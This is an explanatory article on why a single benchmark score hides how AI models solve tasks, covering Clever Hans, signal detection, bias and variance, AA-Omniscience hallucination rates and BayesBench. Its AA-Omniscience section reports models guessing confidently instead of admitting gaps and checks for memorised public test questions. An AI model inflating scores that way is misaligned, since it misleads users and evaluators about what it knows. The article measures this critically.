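# Accuracy and strategy in AI evaluation: what a single score does not show

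## What is the difference between how well a model does and how it does it?

Researchers usually score an AI model's answers to a set of tasks with a single number, such as the percentage of questions it gets right. This number measures how well the model did but doesn't show how it arrived at its answers, because quite different methods can produce the same score. Psychologists ran into this problem long before there were AI models, and they still cite the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners.

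In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse known as Clever Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He did sums, read numbers off cards, gave the weekday of a date and identified musical notes. Thousands of people watched him, including professional trainers, and none could find a signal. In September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no trickery either. Hans also answered strangers correctly while his owner was away, which helped persuade some sceptics that he could calculate.

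The psychologist Carl Stumpf then organised an investigation and had a co-worker, Pfungst, run the experiments. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes giving the horse each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if nobody present had. For sums, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the same problems knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right.

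Tests with large blinders showed that Hans was getting help through his eyes. He answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners had no idea they were doing this. Once Pfungst could make the movements on purpose, he could get any answer he liked. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

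Hans did solve 90 to 100% of the problems when the questioner knew the answer, but people mistakenly took this as proof that he could do arithmetic. Some early checks failed to reveal his method. Sending von Osten away did not help, because other questioners who knew the answer made the same movement. Von Osten's own blinders were so small that Hans could peer round the edge, and a Berlin newspaper reported that he could answer with blinders on. A change of conditions exposes a method only if it takes away something the method needs.

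### Scores, baselines and three meanings of "strategy"

A *capability score* measures how well a model does a task, using a number such as accuracy, average error or total reward. It can be raw or relative to some comparison. For example, in *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take psychology experiments through a web browser and scored their accuracy against that of human participants, so that 0.5 marks the average person.

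A score can also be compared with a *normative baseline*, which is the performance of a method known to be best under stated assumptions. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and nothing else helps to predict it, the best method is to guess heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. A player who guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time. A score of 70% is therefore the best possible on average for this task, although it looks mediocre without the baseline.

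A *strategy* is the way a model gets from input to answer. People use the word for at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. A hypothetical model that adds two-digit numbers but never carries would correctly answer 68 for 23 + 45, but would answer 62 for 27 + 45, which is ten too low.

The *response pattern* is the visible regularity in the model's answers. Here, the answer is right whenever the units digits add up to nine or less, and exactly ten too low otherwise. Describing this pattern requires no theory of how the model gets its answers.

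The *rule* is a principle that would produce the pattern, in this case "add the tens, add the units, drop any carry". It also predicts how the model should answer sums that nobody has tried yet.

The *algorithm* is the sequence of computations inside the network. One network might store a table of sums for all hundred pairs of digits and look up each column. Another might calculate each column. If both then drop the carry, they follow the same rule and give the same answer to every problem, so no number of test problems can distinguish them by their answers.

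On randomly chosen two-digit sums, this model would score 55%, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits need no carry. On a test that happened to contain no carrying, it would score 100%, the same as a model that adds properly. Its rule would then be a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the test items but isn't the one the test's designers had in mind. A single sum that needs a carry, such as 27 + 45, would distinguish the two models. An item like this, on which two candidate strategies lead to different answers, is a *diagnostic item*.

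Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply these levels to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, so a normative baseline belongs here. The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation, which in a neural network means weights and units. Ku and colleagues argue that the ideal solution is useful even when a model only roughly approximates it, because the model's departures from it are what need explaining at the other levels.

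### One behaviour, several possible processes

Several different cognitive processes can generate any one behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. Hans, for example, could have tapped seven times for 3 plus 4 by doing arithmetic, but he did it by watching a man's head. The problem isn't limited to test answers. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of a smile, which probably means happiness in a baby, means terror in a monkey, and in a robot is the output of a program that has classified a human face.

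Most comparisons of minds have relied on what Taylor and colleagues call success testing, in which the experimenter checks whether the subject solves the problem. An accuracy benchmark is a success test. Their alternative is signature testing, in which the experimenter looks for characteristic errors, biases and other patterns in how the subject handles information. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, they object to success testing because an animal may solve a problem without using the mechanism that a human would use. The animal and the human may then still fail in different situations.

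A choice between two jars shows the difference. Each jar holds a mixture of treats and duds, and an animal gets one hidden object from the jar it picks. If jar A has 20 treats and 10 duds, and jar B has 10 treats and 20 duds, an animal that compares proportions picks A. An animal that just avoids the jar with more duds also picks A, so a success test would pass them both. If A instead has 60 treats and 30 duds, and B has 5 treats and 20 duds, A is still much the better choice, with two-thirds treats against one-fifth. But B has fewer duds, so the animal that avoids duds picks B. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, report that capuchin monkeys appear to avoid the jar with more duds, while great apes and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare proportions.

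Signatures appear in language models too. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. For a system that counts one letter at a time, 29 should be no harder than 30. The likely explanation is that GPT-4 learned by predicting text, and the number 30 is more common in written text. Averaging the two results into one accuracy score would have hidden this difference.

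*CogArena* gives an extreme example of a success score that shows nothing about ability. Fernandez and colleagues gave separate scores for completing an experiment, for accuracy, and for reproducing the patterns that people reliably show in it. A script that pressed random keys got a perfect completion score, but none of the four inexpensive models in the main study did. Even in sessions where a model passed every completion check, it reproduced only 40% of the human patterns that the data allowed the researchers to test.

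That figure needs careful interpretation because some human patterns aren't worth copying. Fernandez and colleagues therefore sorted the patterns into capacities, which a normative model of the task would also show, and biases, which depart from the normative model or express a preference that no such model prescribes. In one task, the agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied the agent's previous move. The best policy is to cooperate until the last round, and to return to cooperating immediately after any defection. People tend to retaliate, so retaliation counts as a bias, and an agent that doesn't retaliate may be playing better than they do. The agents reproduced 31% of the capacity patterns and 66% of the biases. The biases may be better evidence of *how* a system does a task, because any good method should show the capacities, while only some methods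 produce a particular bias.

A signature narrows the possible processes to those that would produce it, but there may be several, including some that nobody has thought of. A missing signature is also hard to interpret. People respond faster when a cloud of moving dots drifts more uniformly. The *CogArena* agents never did, but the software showed them still screenshots, and a single screenshot contains no motion.

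### Performance and competence

The screenshot problem is an example of the difference between competence and performance, a distinction linguists and psychologists have drawn since Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. *Competence* is the underlying ability, and *performance* is what a system does on a given occasion. For example, someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people comparing humans with machines had neglected this distinction, especially when the machines failed.

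Some readers are uneasy about saying that a machine "knows" something. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a normative standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

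Performance can differ from competence in either direction. A student can pass an exam by cheating, without the competence it tests, or fail it by panicking, despite having that competence. AI researchers already worried about cases of the first kind, such as Hans's, and Firestone wanted them to take the second kind as seriously. He took research on infants as an example to follow. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as though surprised. They had some understanding that objects need support, but a test that depended on their hands could not reveal it.

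Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it makes this sort of allowance, and applies the idea to image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Some classifiers confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels looked like proof that classifiers don't process images the way people do, but at least part of the strangeness came from the fixed list of labels a classifier has to choose from. It can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When experimenters made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the classifier more often than chance would produce.

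If every failure can be blamed on the test, no failure will ever count as evidence that a machine lacks an ability. Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, and sometimes the failure remains. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability. Firestone interprets one result about machines in the same way. Nine convolutional image networks, a type then in common use, performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had made no progress after a million. The pictures were simple and the labels were the same for people and networks, so the most likely cause of the failure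 was the networks themselves.

The format of a question often keeps a language model from showing what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank tested grammar in two ways. They showed a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better English. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence, without asking it a question. The second method often gave better results. Answering questions about grammar is an extra task on top of being sensitive to grammar, and some models failed at the extra task. Format can also affect long sums. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, point out that language models process text in chunks called tokens, which may bundle several digits together, and that performance on large numbers improves greatly when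 researchers reduce this problem.

*Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* names the two mistakes that the distinction guards against. Anthropomorphism is reading human-like tendencies into a model too easily. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is missing or dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a recognisably human form.

Millière and Rathkopf think we should judge a model's method by how general it is. The second mistake is to dismiss a method as fake because humans don't use it. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way, whereas one that had memorised a giant table of whole sums would not be, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. A general procedure can still involve looking things up. The table of digit pairs from the earlier example has only a hundred entries, but it is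 enough to add numbers of any length if the network works column by column and carries.

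## Why can two models with the same score be using different strategies?

Most test scores are averages over many items, and very different sets of results can have the same average. On a ten-question quiz, there are 252 ways to get exactly five right. Two models that both score 50% might have answered the same five questions correctly, or they might have no correct answers in common. The information lost in the average depends on the kind of task.

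### Noise and bias in estimates

Suppose two models estimate the lengths of lines in pictures. The lines are 50 cm long on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from their average) of 10 cm. One model is noisy. Its answers for lines of any given length average out to the true length, but they have a standard deviation of 6 cm. The other model has no noise, but it moves every answer 60% of the way from the true length towards the 50 cm average, so it answers 58 cm for every 70 cm line and 42 cm for every 30 cm line.

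Researchers often score estimates by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The noisy model scores 6, because its errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 6. The shrinking model is off by 60% of each line's distance from the average, and those distances have a standard deviation of 10, so it also scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. A model that ignored the pictures and answered 50 cm every time would score 10. Dividing by that baseline gives both models a relative error of 0.6, so they are still tied.

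The tie comes from the way squared errors add up. *Bias* is the gap between a model's average answer for lines of a given length and the true length. *Variance* is the square of the standard deviation of the answers around their own average. Any single error is the sum of two parts: the distance from the answer to the model's average answer for that length, and the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring the sum gives the squares of both parts plus twice their product. The product averages out to zero, because deviations from an average always cancel, and what remains is

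mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The noisy model has no bias and a variance of 36. The shrinking model has no variance, but its squared bias averages 36 over the test; it is zero for a 50 cm line and 144 for a 70 cm line. Checking whether the answers are too high or too low overall wouldn't distinguish the models either, because the shrinking model overestimates short lines by as much as it underestimates long ones.

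The two models have the same error only on this set of lines. If the lengths varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the noisy model's error would still be 6, but the shrinking model's would rise to 12. If they varied half as much, the shrinking model's error would drop to 3. The shrinking model also puts any set of lines in the correct order, while the noisy one sometimes swaps two that are close in length. Someone who knew about the shrinkage could remove it by multiplying each answer's distance from 50 by 2.5, but no similar correction would remove the noise from a single answer.

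An experimenter can tell the models apart by collecting many answers for lines of the same length and checking whether the answers scatter or all miss by the same amount. The pictures should differ in other ways, such as the line's position, because a program without randomness always gives the same answer to the same picture, even if its errors vary from one picture to the next. Scatter can still have several causes, since noise of 6 could come from one measurement or from averaging two independent measurements with noise of about 8.5 each.

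### Sensitivity and criterion in yes/no judgements

Suppose two models examine 1,000 X-rays, of which 500 show a fracture. Model A reports a fracture in 400 of the 500 broken bones and 100 of the 500 healthy ones, for a *hit rate* of 80% and a *false alarm rate* of 20%. Model B reports a fracture in 490 of the broken bones and 190 of the healthy ones, for a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 38%. Model A is right about 400 broken and 400 healthy bones, and Model B is right about 490 broken and 310 healthy ones, so both have an accuracy of 80%.

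Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon applied it to perception. The theory divides a judgement like this into two steps. First, each X-ray gives the model some evidence for a fracture. The amount follows a bell curve for healthy bones and another, overlapping bell curve with a higher average for broken ones. The model then answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative criterion means the model needs little evidence to answer "yes".

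Both quantities follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For Model A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. For Model B, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.38) is −0.31, so d′ is 2.36 and c is −0.87.

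According to this theory, Model B is much better at telling broken bones from healthy ones, but it is no more accurate than Model A because it answers "yes" too readily. Moving its cutoff to the midpoint would raise its accuracy to 88%. Model A's cutoff is already at the midpoint, so moving it wouldn't raise its accuracy. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and a hospital may not. Model B missed 10 fractures and Model A missed 100, so a hospital that gives every reported fracture a second look might well prefer Model B as it is.

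As with the lines, the models tie only when half the X-rays show a fracture. If 10% did, Model A would still be right 80% of the time, but Model B would be right only 66% of the time. If 90% did, Model B would be right 94% of the time. Two models can therefore tie on a benchmark that is half positive and half negative but perform very differently in a clinic.

The calculation of d′ assumes two overlapping bell curves, so it may not measure the model's real ability. An older kind of theory assumes that the model either detects the state of the bone or has no information and guesses. Suppose Model A detects the answer for 60% of X-rays and guesses "yes" on half of the rest. It then gets 60% + 20% = 80% hits and 20% false alarms, as before. Suppose Model B also detects the answer for 60%, but guesses "yes" on 95% of the rest. It then gets 60% + 38% = 98% hits and 38% false alarms, which also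 matches. Under this theory, the two models have the same ability and differ only in how often they guess "yes".

So the same four percentages support opposite conclusions about whether Model B is the better model. To decide between them, an experimenter could tell Model A that missing a fracture is far worse than a false alarm, and keep raising the stakes until its hit rate reached 98%. Its false alarm rate should then be about 64% if the bell-curve theory is right, but only 38% if the guessing theory is right. Psychologists often get the same information with less effort by asking for confidence ratings and treating each level of confidence as a separate cutoff.

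### Rules that usually agree

Two models can also get similar scores because a test has few diagnostic items. If only 20 sums in a test of 1,000 need a carry, those 20 are the diagnostic items. A model that adds properly scores 100%, and the model from the previous section that adds but never carries scores 98%.

The accuracy of any two rules can't differ by more than the share of diagnostic items. The rules give identical answers on the other 980 items, so they get the same number of those right. Any difference has to come from the 20 diagnostic items, so it can be at most 2 percentage points. If each rule is right on ten of the 20, the scores will be identical.

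On a 1,000-item test, a model that is right about 90% of the time has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±1.9 points, almost as large as the biggest gap the two rules could produce. With 100,000 sums in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about ±0.2 points, and a 2-point gap would be unmistakable. But we still couldn't tell what caused the gap, because a model that adds properly and makes a random slip on one sum in fifty would also score 98%.

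Scoring the 20 diagnostic sums separately distinguishes the two models without adding any items. The model that never carries gets none of them right, and the one that slips usually gets 19 or 20. The original results already contained this information, but the 20 sums counted for only 2% of the average.

Very high scores cause a more serious problem, because they limit how often one model can be right where the other is wrong. If two models each score 95%, each is wrong on 5% of items, so this can happen on at most 10% of items. At 99% the limit is 2%, and at 100% it is zero. If each item has only one correct answer, two models with perfect scores have given identical answers, and no analysis of those answers can tell the models apart. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. With few or no mistakes to compare, methods such as error consistency, which measures how far two models are right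 and wrong on the same items, also stop working.

Test designers usually deal with a ceiling by making the test harder. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, did so in October when it updated AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It removed saturated questions, which models had come to answer correctly almost every time, and added new ones. Most models then scored lower, although they had not changed. Harder questions lead to more errors, but not necessarily the errors that separate two strategies. For example, an arithmetic test could move from two-digit to ten-digit numbers and still contain no sum that needs a carry.

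The same update did test for one particular strategy, memorising the published questions. Models that had memorised AA-Omniscience's public questions should do better on those than on the questions Artificial Analysis had kept private. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower. Memorisation therefore can't have helped much in general, though individual models may have gained from it.

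### What a model does when it doesn't know

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or guess, and an ordinary accuracy score gives zero for both a refusal and a wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge as well as how much they know. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 private questions with open answers, so a model can't score well by picking options at random.

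Accuracy is the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers as a percentage of all responses that weren't correct, including refusals and partly correct answers. A model with a rate of 100% gives an incorrect answer every time it doesn't give a correct one. Despite the name, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are incorrect. The *net score* is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, and it ranges from −100 to 100.

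Whether a model scores better by guessing or declining depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a guess has probability p of being right. Under accuracy, a guess scores p on average and declining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. As Artificial Analysis (2025) noted when it launched the test, this gives models, and the labs that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three times the credit for a right one, guessing would raise the expected score only if p were above 75%. No penalty is correct for every purpose, since a false answer matters more in a medical record than in a pub quiz.

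Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. Its accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The older Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% accuracy, so Astra's is probably at least that high. If it is 68%, Astra gives false answers to about 190 of every 1,000 questions.

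Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 are calculated from each model's other two figures, and the counts are rounded.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 1,000 questions | Declined or partly right per 1,000 | Net score |
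|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 220 | 100 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 175 | 175 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 45 | 375 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 20 | 500 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of these models, and Argon has the lowest by a wide margin. Their net scores are the same, although Fable 5.1 gives eleven times as many false answers as Argon. Subtracting false answers penalizes guessing, but a knowledgeable model that guesses a lot can still get the same net score as a less knowledgeable one that rarely guesses.

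A third way of combining the figures breaks the tie in Argon's favor. For its Intelligence Index, which merges nine tests into one score, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. With these weights, Argon earns about 9.6 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the weights the evaluator chooses.

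How often models guess can also change with little or no change in accuracy. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a drop in accuracy. This is one of the largest differences between the two models, and the accuracy figures alone don't show it.

Even together, accuracy and hallucination rate do not fully separate knowledge from caution. Argon declined or only partly answered half of the questions. It may lack those facts and be good at detecting the gaps, or it may have learned many of them but answer only when its confidence is very high, like an X-ray model with a strict criterion. Carbon gave about 100 more correct answers per thousand than Argon and about 25 more false ones, which could mean that it has learned more facts, needs less confidence before answering,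 or both. One way to find out would be to make Argon answer the questions it had declined. If it got many of them right, caution would partly explain its low accuracy.

### One equation with several unknowns

The estimation example makes it possible to write down exactly what a score leaves undetermined. Let k be the fraction of each line's distance from the average that a model preserves in its answers, and let n be the standard deviation of its noise. The noisy model has k = 1 and n = 6, and the shrinking model has k = 0.4 and n = 0. For any model of this kind, a root mean squared error of 6 means that

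100 × (1 − k)² + n² = 36.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions. A model with k = 0.6 and noise of about 4.5 fits. A model with k = 1.6 and no noise also fits, but it exaggerates the differences between lines, while the shrinking model reduces them. If we plot 10 × (1 − k) on one axis and n on the other, the solutions form a half-circle of radius 6.

Testing the models on a million lines would fix the radius very precisely, showing that the error was, say, 6.00 rather than 5.9 or 6.1. But every point on the half-circle would remain possible, because a larger test of the same kind only gives a better estimate of the same average. To find which point describes a model, the experimenter can plot its answers against the true lengths. The slope of the line fitted to this plot is k, and the equation then gives n.

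The candidates have to differ on the second measurement. The average signed error doesn't help here because it is zero everywhere on the half-circle, and dividing the error by the constant guesser's error only rescales it. In the X-ray example, the hit rate is enough. Combined with the accuracy and the share of fractures, it gives the false alarm rate, and d′ and c can then be calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

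The number of measurements a researcher needs depends on how many possible differences between the models they consider. A model might shrink its answers towards 45 cm instead of 50 cm, or its noise might grow with the length of the line, and each possibility adds another unknown. The equations also depend on an assumption about how the model works. In the X-ray example, two measured rates were enough to solve for two unknowns under either theory, but the theories gave different answers about which model had more information.

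## Does matching an ideal observer show that a model works like one?

An *ideal observer* is a mathematical decision-maker that makes the best possible use of noisy information. Psychologists often work out what an ideal observer would do in an experiment and check how closely people match it, and AI researchers have begun to do the same with language models. A close match shows that a model does the task well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model does it, because some much simpler methods come almost as close.

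### Weighing two sources

Many of these experiments study *cue combination*, which means estimating one quantity from two or more imperfect sources. Someone judging the height of a block, for example, can both look at it and feel it. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that people combine sight and touch by taking the weighted average that varies least. If neither source is biased and their errors are independent, this average weights each source in proportion to one divided by its variance.

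For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the first is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

and the combined estimate has a variance of

σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

If sight has a standard deviation of 3 mm and touch 4 mm, sight gets a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and touch gets 0.36. The combined variance is 144/25 = 5.76, so the standard deviation is 2.4 mm. The combined estimate is more precise than either source alone because independent errors partly cancel.

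An observer who doesn't know which source is better might take the plain average. That gives a standard deviation of ½ × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5 mm. The observer's *efficiency* is the ideal error divided by the observer's error, here 2.4/2.5 = 0.96. An experimenter would need more than a thousand trials to be reasonably sure that this observer wasn't ideal.

The results change when one source is much worse than the other. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, the ideal weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and plain averaging has an efficiency of only about 0.2. But an observer who ignores the worse source has an efficiency of 0.995.

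| Rule | Error with sources of 3 and 4 | Efficiency | Error with sources of 1 and 10 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights | 2.4 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Plain average | 2.5 | 0.96 | 5.02 | 0.20 |
| Better source only | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Random switching | 3.39 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The random switcher copies one source on each trial instead of mixing them. Its probability of picking a source equals the weight the ideal observer gives that source, so if the sources have standard deviations of 3 and 4, it copies the more reliable one 64% of the time. Its answers have the same average as the ideal observer's but exactly twice the variance.

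A model can therefore reach an efficiency near 1 with the wrong rule, and which wrong rules can do this depends on the sources the experimenter chose. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* treats inferring a strategy from a score as a matter of probability. Our confidence in a strategy should depend on how plausible it was beforehand and how likely each rival strategy was to produce the same result. An efficiency of about 0.97 with sources of 3 and 4 barely favours the ideal rule over plain averaging, while the same efficiency with sources of 1 and 10 practically rules out averaging.

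### How Ernst and Banks tested people

Ernst and Banks asked people to judge which of two ridges was taller. A mirror hid the person's hand and showed the ridge as a three-dimensional image made of dots, while two robotic devices pushed back against the thumb and finger to simulate its feel. The experimenters could make the ridge look one height and feel another. They could also make the image less reliable by moving the dots randomly towards or away from the viewer.

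They first measured each sense alone. To tell two ridges apart reliably by touch, people needed the heights to differ by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% when the image was clean and 20% when it was noisiest. From these figures, the formula predicts that the weight on sight will fall from about 0.82 to 0.15 as noise increases.

People then looked at and felt each ridge at the same time, with the seen and felt heights differing by up to 6 mm. The perceived height moved from the seen height towards the felt one as the image got noisier, closely matching the predicted weights. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second or so that each ridge was present, rather than relying on a fixed habit of trusting their eyes.

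An observer that randomly switches between the senses could have passed this test, though, because it has the same average weights as an ideal observer. Ernst and Banks ruled this out by also measuring how precise people were. With both senses available, people could detect smaller differences than with either sense alone, by about the amount the formula predicts. Switching could not produce this improvement, because its precision falls between those of the two senses.

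Even this double match doesn't show that the brain calculates variances, and Ernst and Banks point out that it may not need to. Suppose that one group of nerve cells responds to seen height and another to felt height, and each cell responds most to its own preferred height. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity, and a noisy one produces a low, broad hump. Multiplying the two patterns point by point gives a combined peak closer to the sharper one, which produces the ideal weighting without the brain ever working out a weight. In the terms used earlier, the experiment supports a rule but doesn't show which algorithm the brain uses to carry it out.

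Whether the errors are independent also matters. If the errors of the 3 mm and 4 mm sources had a correlation of 0.75, the best policy would be to ignore the worse source. An observer who did so would seem to neglect useful information when compared with an ideal observer that wrongly assumed independence.

### BayesBench

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) applied these methods to nine AI models in a test called BayesBench. The models had to locate a marker on a line and estimate the ratio of a short line to a longer one, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the length of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came in text, in images and in both together. In text, a line was a row of typed characters and the path was a written description.

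Each model did many trials in a row and could see the earlier questions and its own earlier answers. Ma and colleagues asked for only a number, without reasoning. They could not switch off reasoning in GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, so they set it to the lowest level. They then changed the conditions by blurring the images, lengthening or shortening the visible history, and adding information to the prompt.

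The visible history matters because earlier experience is also a source of information. Someone who has seen lines of about 50 cm all morning has reason to suspect that an apparent 70 cm line is really a bit shorter. The *static Bayesian observer*, the main model that Ma and colleagues fitted, combines the present input x with a fixed expectation μₚ:

estimate = (1 − w) × x + w × μₚ, where w = τₚ / (τₚ + τₓ).

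Here τₚ is the precision of the expectation and τₓ is the precision of the measurement, where precision is one divided by the variance. The *prior weight*, w, is the share of the estimate that comes from earlier expectation. In the previous section's example, lines averaged 50 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An ideal observer with measurement noise of 6 cm would use a prior weight of 36/136, or about 0.26, and cut its error from 6 cm to 5.1 cm. If blur raised the noise to 10 cm, the ideal prior weight would rise to 0.5.

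An ideal observer therefore pulls its answers towards the average, but a model that does the same isn't necessarily an ideal observer. The shrinking model in that example had a prior weight of 0.6 and no noise. An ideal observer would shrink its answers that much only if its measurements had noise of about 12 cm, and its answers would then scatter by about 5 cm. With no noise, it wouldn't shrink them at all.

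The equation also describes a straight line when we plot the estimate against x. With a suitable μₚ, it fits any straight line with a slope between 0 and 1, so a good fit can't distinguish a Bayesian observer from a model that simply shifts its estimates towards a particular number. Ma and colleagues recognise this. They also fitted a sequential observer, which updates its expectation after every trial, but they base their argument on how the prior weight changes when conditions change, rather than on how well any model fits under fixed conditions.

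### The three measures

Ma and colleagues measure accuracy with *normalised error*, the same measure as the relative error in the line example. It is a model's root mean squared error divided by that of a program that always answers with the middle of the range.

They measure efficiency by comparing a model's answers when it has both text and image with a mix of the answers it gives to each alone:

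relative efficiency = normalised error of the reference mix / normalised error of the model.

One reference mix weights the text and image answers by how much each varies, without checking them against the correct answers, so a source that is consistently wrong can still get a high weight. The other first corrects each source for its typical bias and then allows for any correlation between the sources' errors.

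The *Bayesian Consistency Score* covers five changes of condition, each of which should make an ideal observer rely more on its expectations: a prompt about noise, a prompt giving the range of recent values, constant blur, gradually increasing blur, and a longer history. For each change on each task, a model gets

- +1 if its prior weight rises or stays the same,
- −1 if its prior weight falls,
- 0 if its prior weight ends up above 0.9, because it is then practically ignoring the question.

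With five changes and three tasks, totals run from −15 to 15.

Ma and colleagues class accuracy and efficiency as measures of capability, and only consistency as a measure of strategy. Efficiency compares a model's performance with a target set by a Bayesian formula, but a model can reach that target without using the formula. For example, a model that always takes plain averages gets perfect efficiency when its two sources are equally good, because equal weights happen to be optimal in that case.

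### What the models did

The strongest models matched or beat the accuracy of the people who took the same tests. More accurate models also tended to score higher on consistency and show more evidence of Bayesian behaviour overall. Ma and colleagues note that this correlation didn't have to exist, since a model that reads every input perfectly would gain no accuracy from using its expectations and would show no Bayesian pattern.

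The table gives their consistency scores for each task, with totals added. The scores aren't whole numbers, presumably because they are averages over repeated resamples of the data.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
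| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
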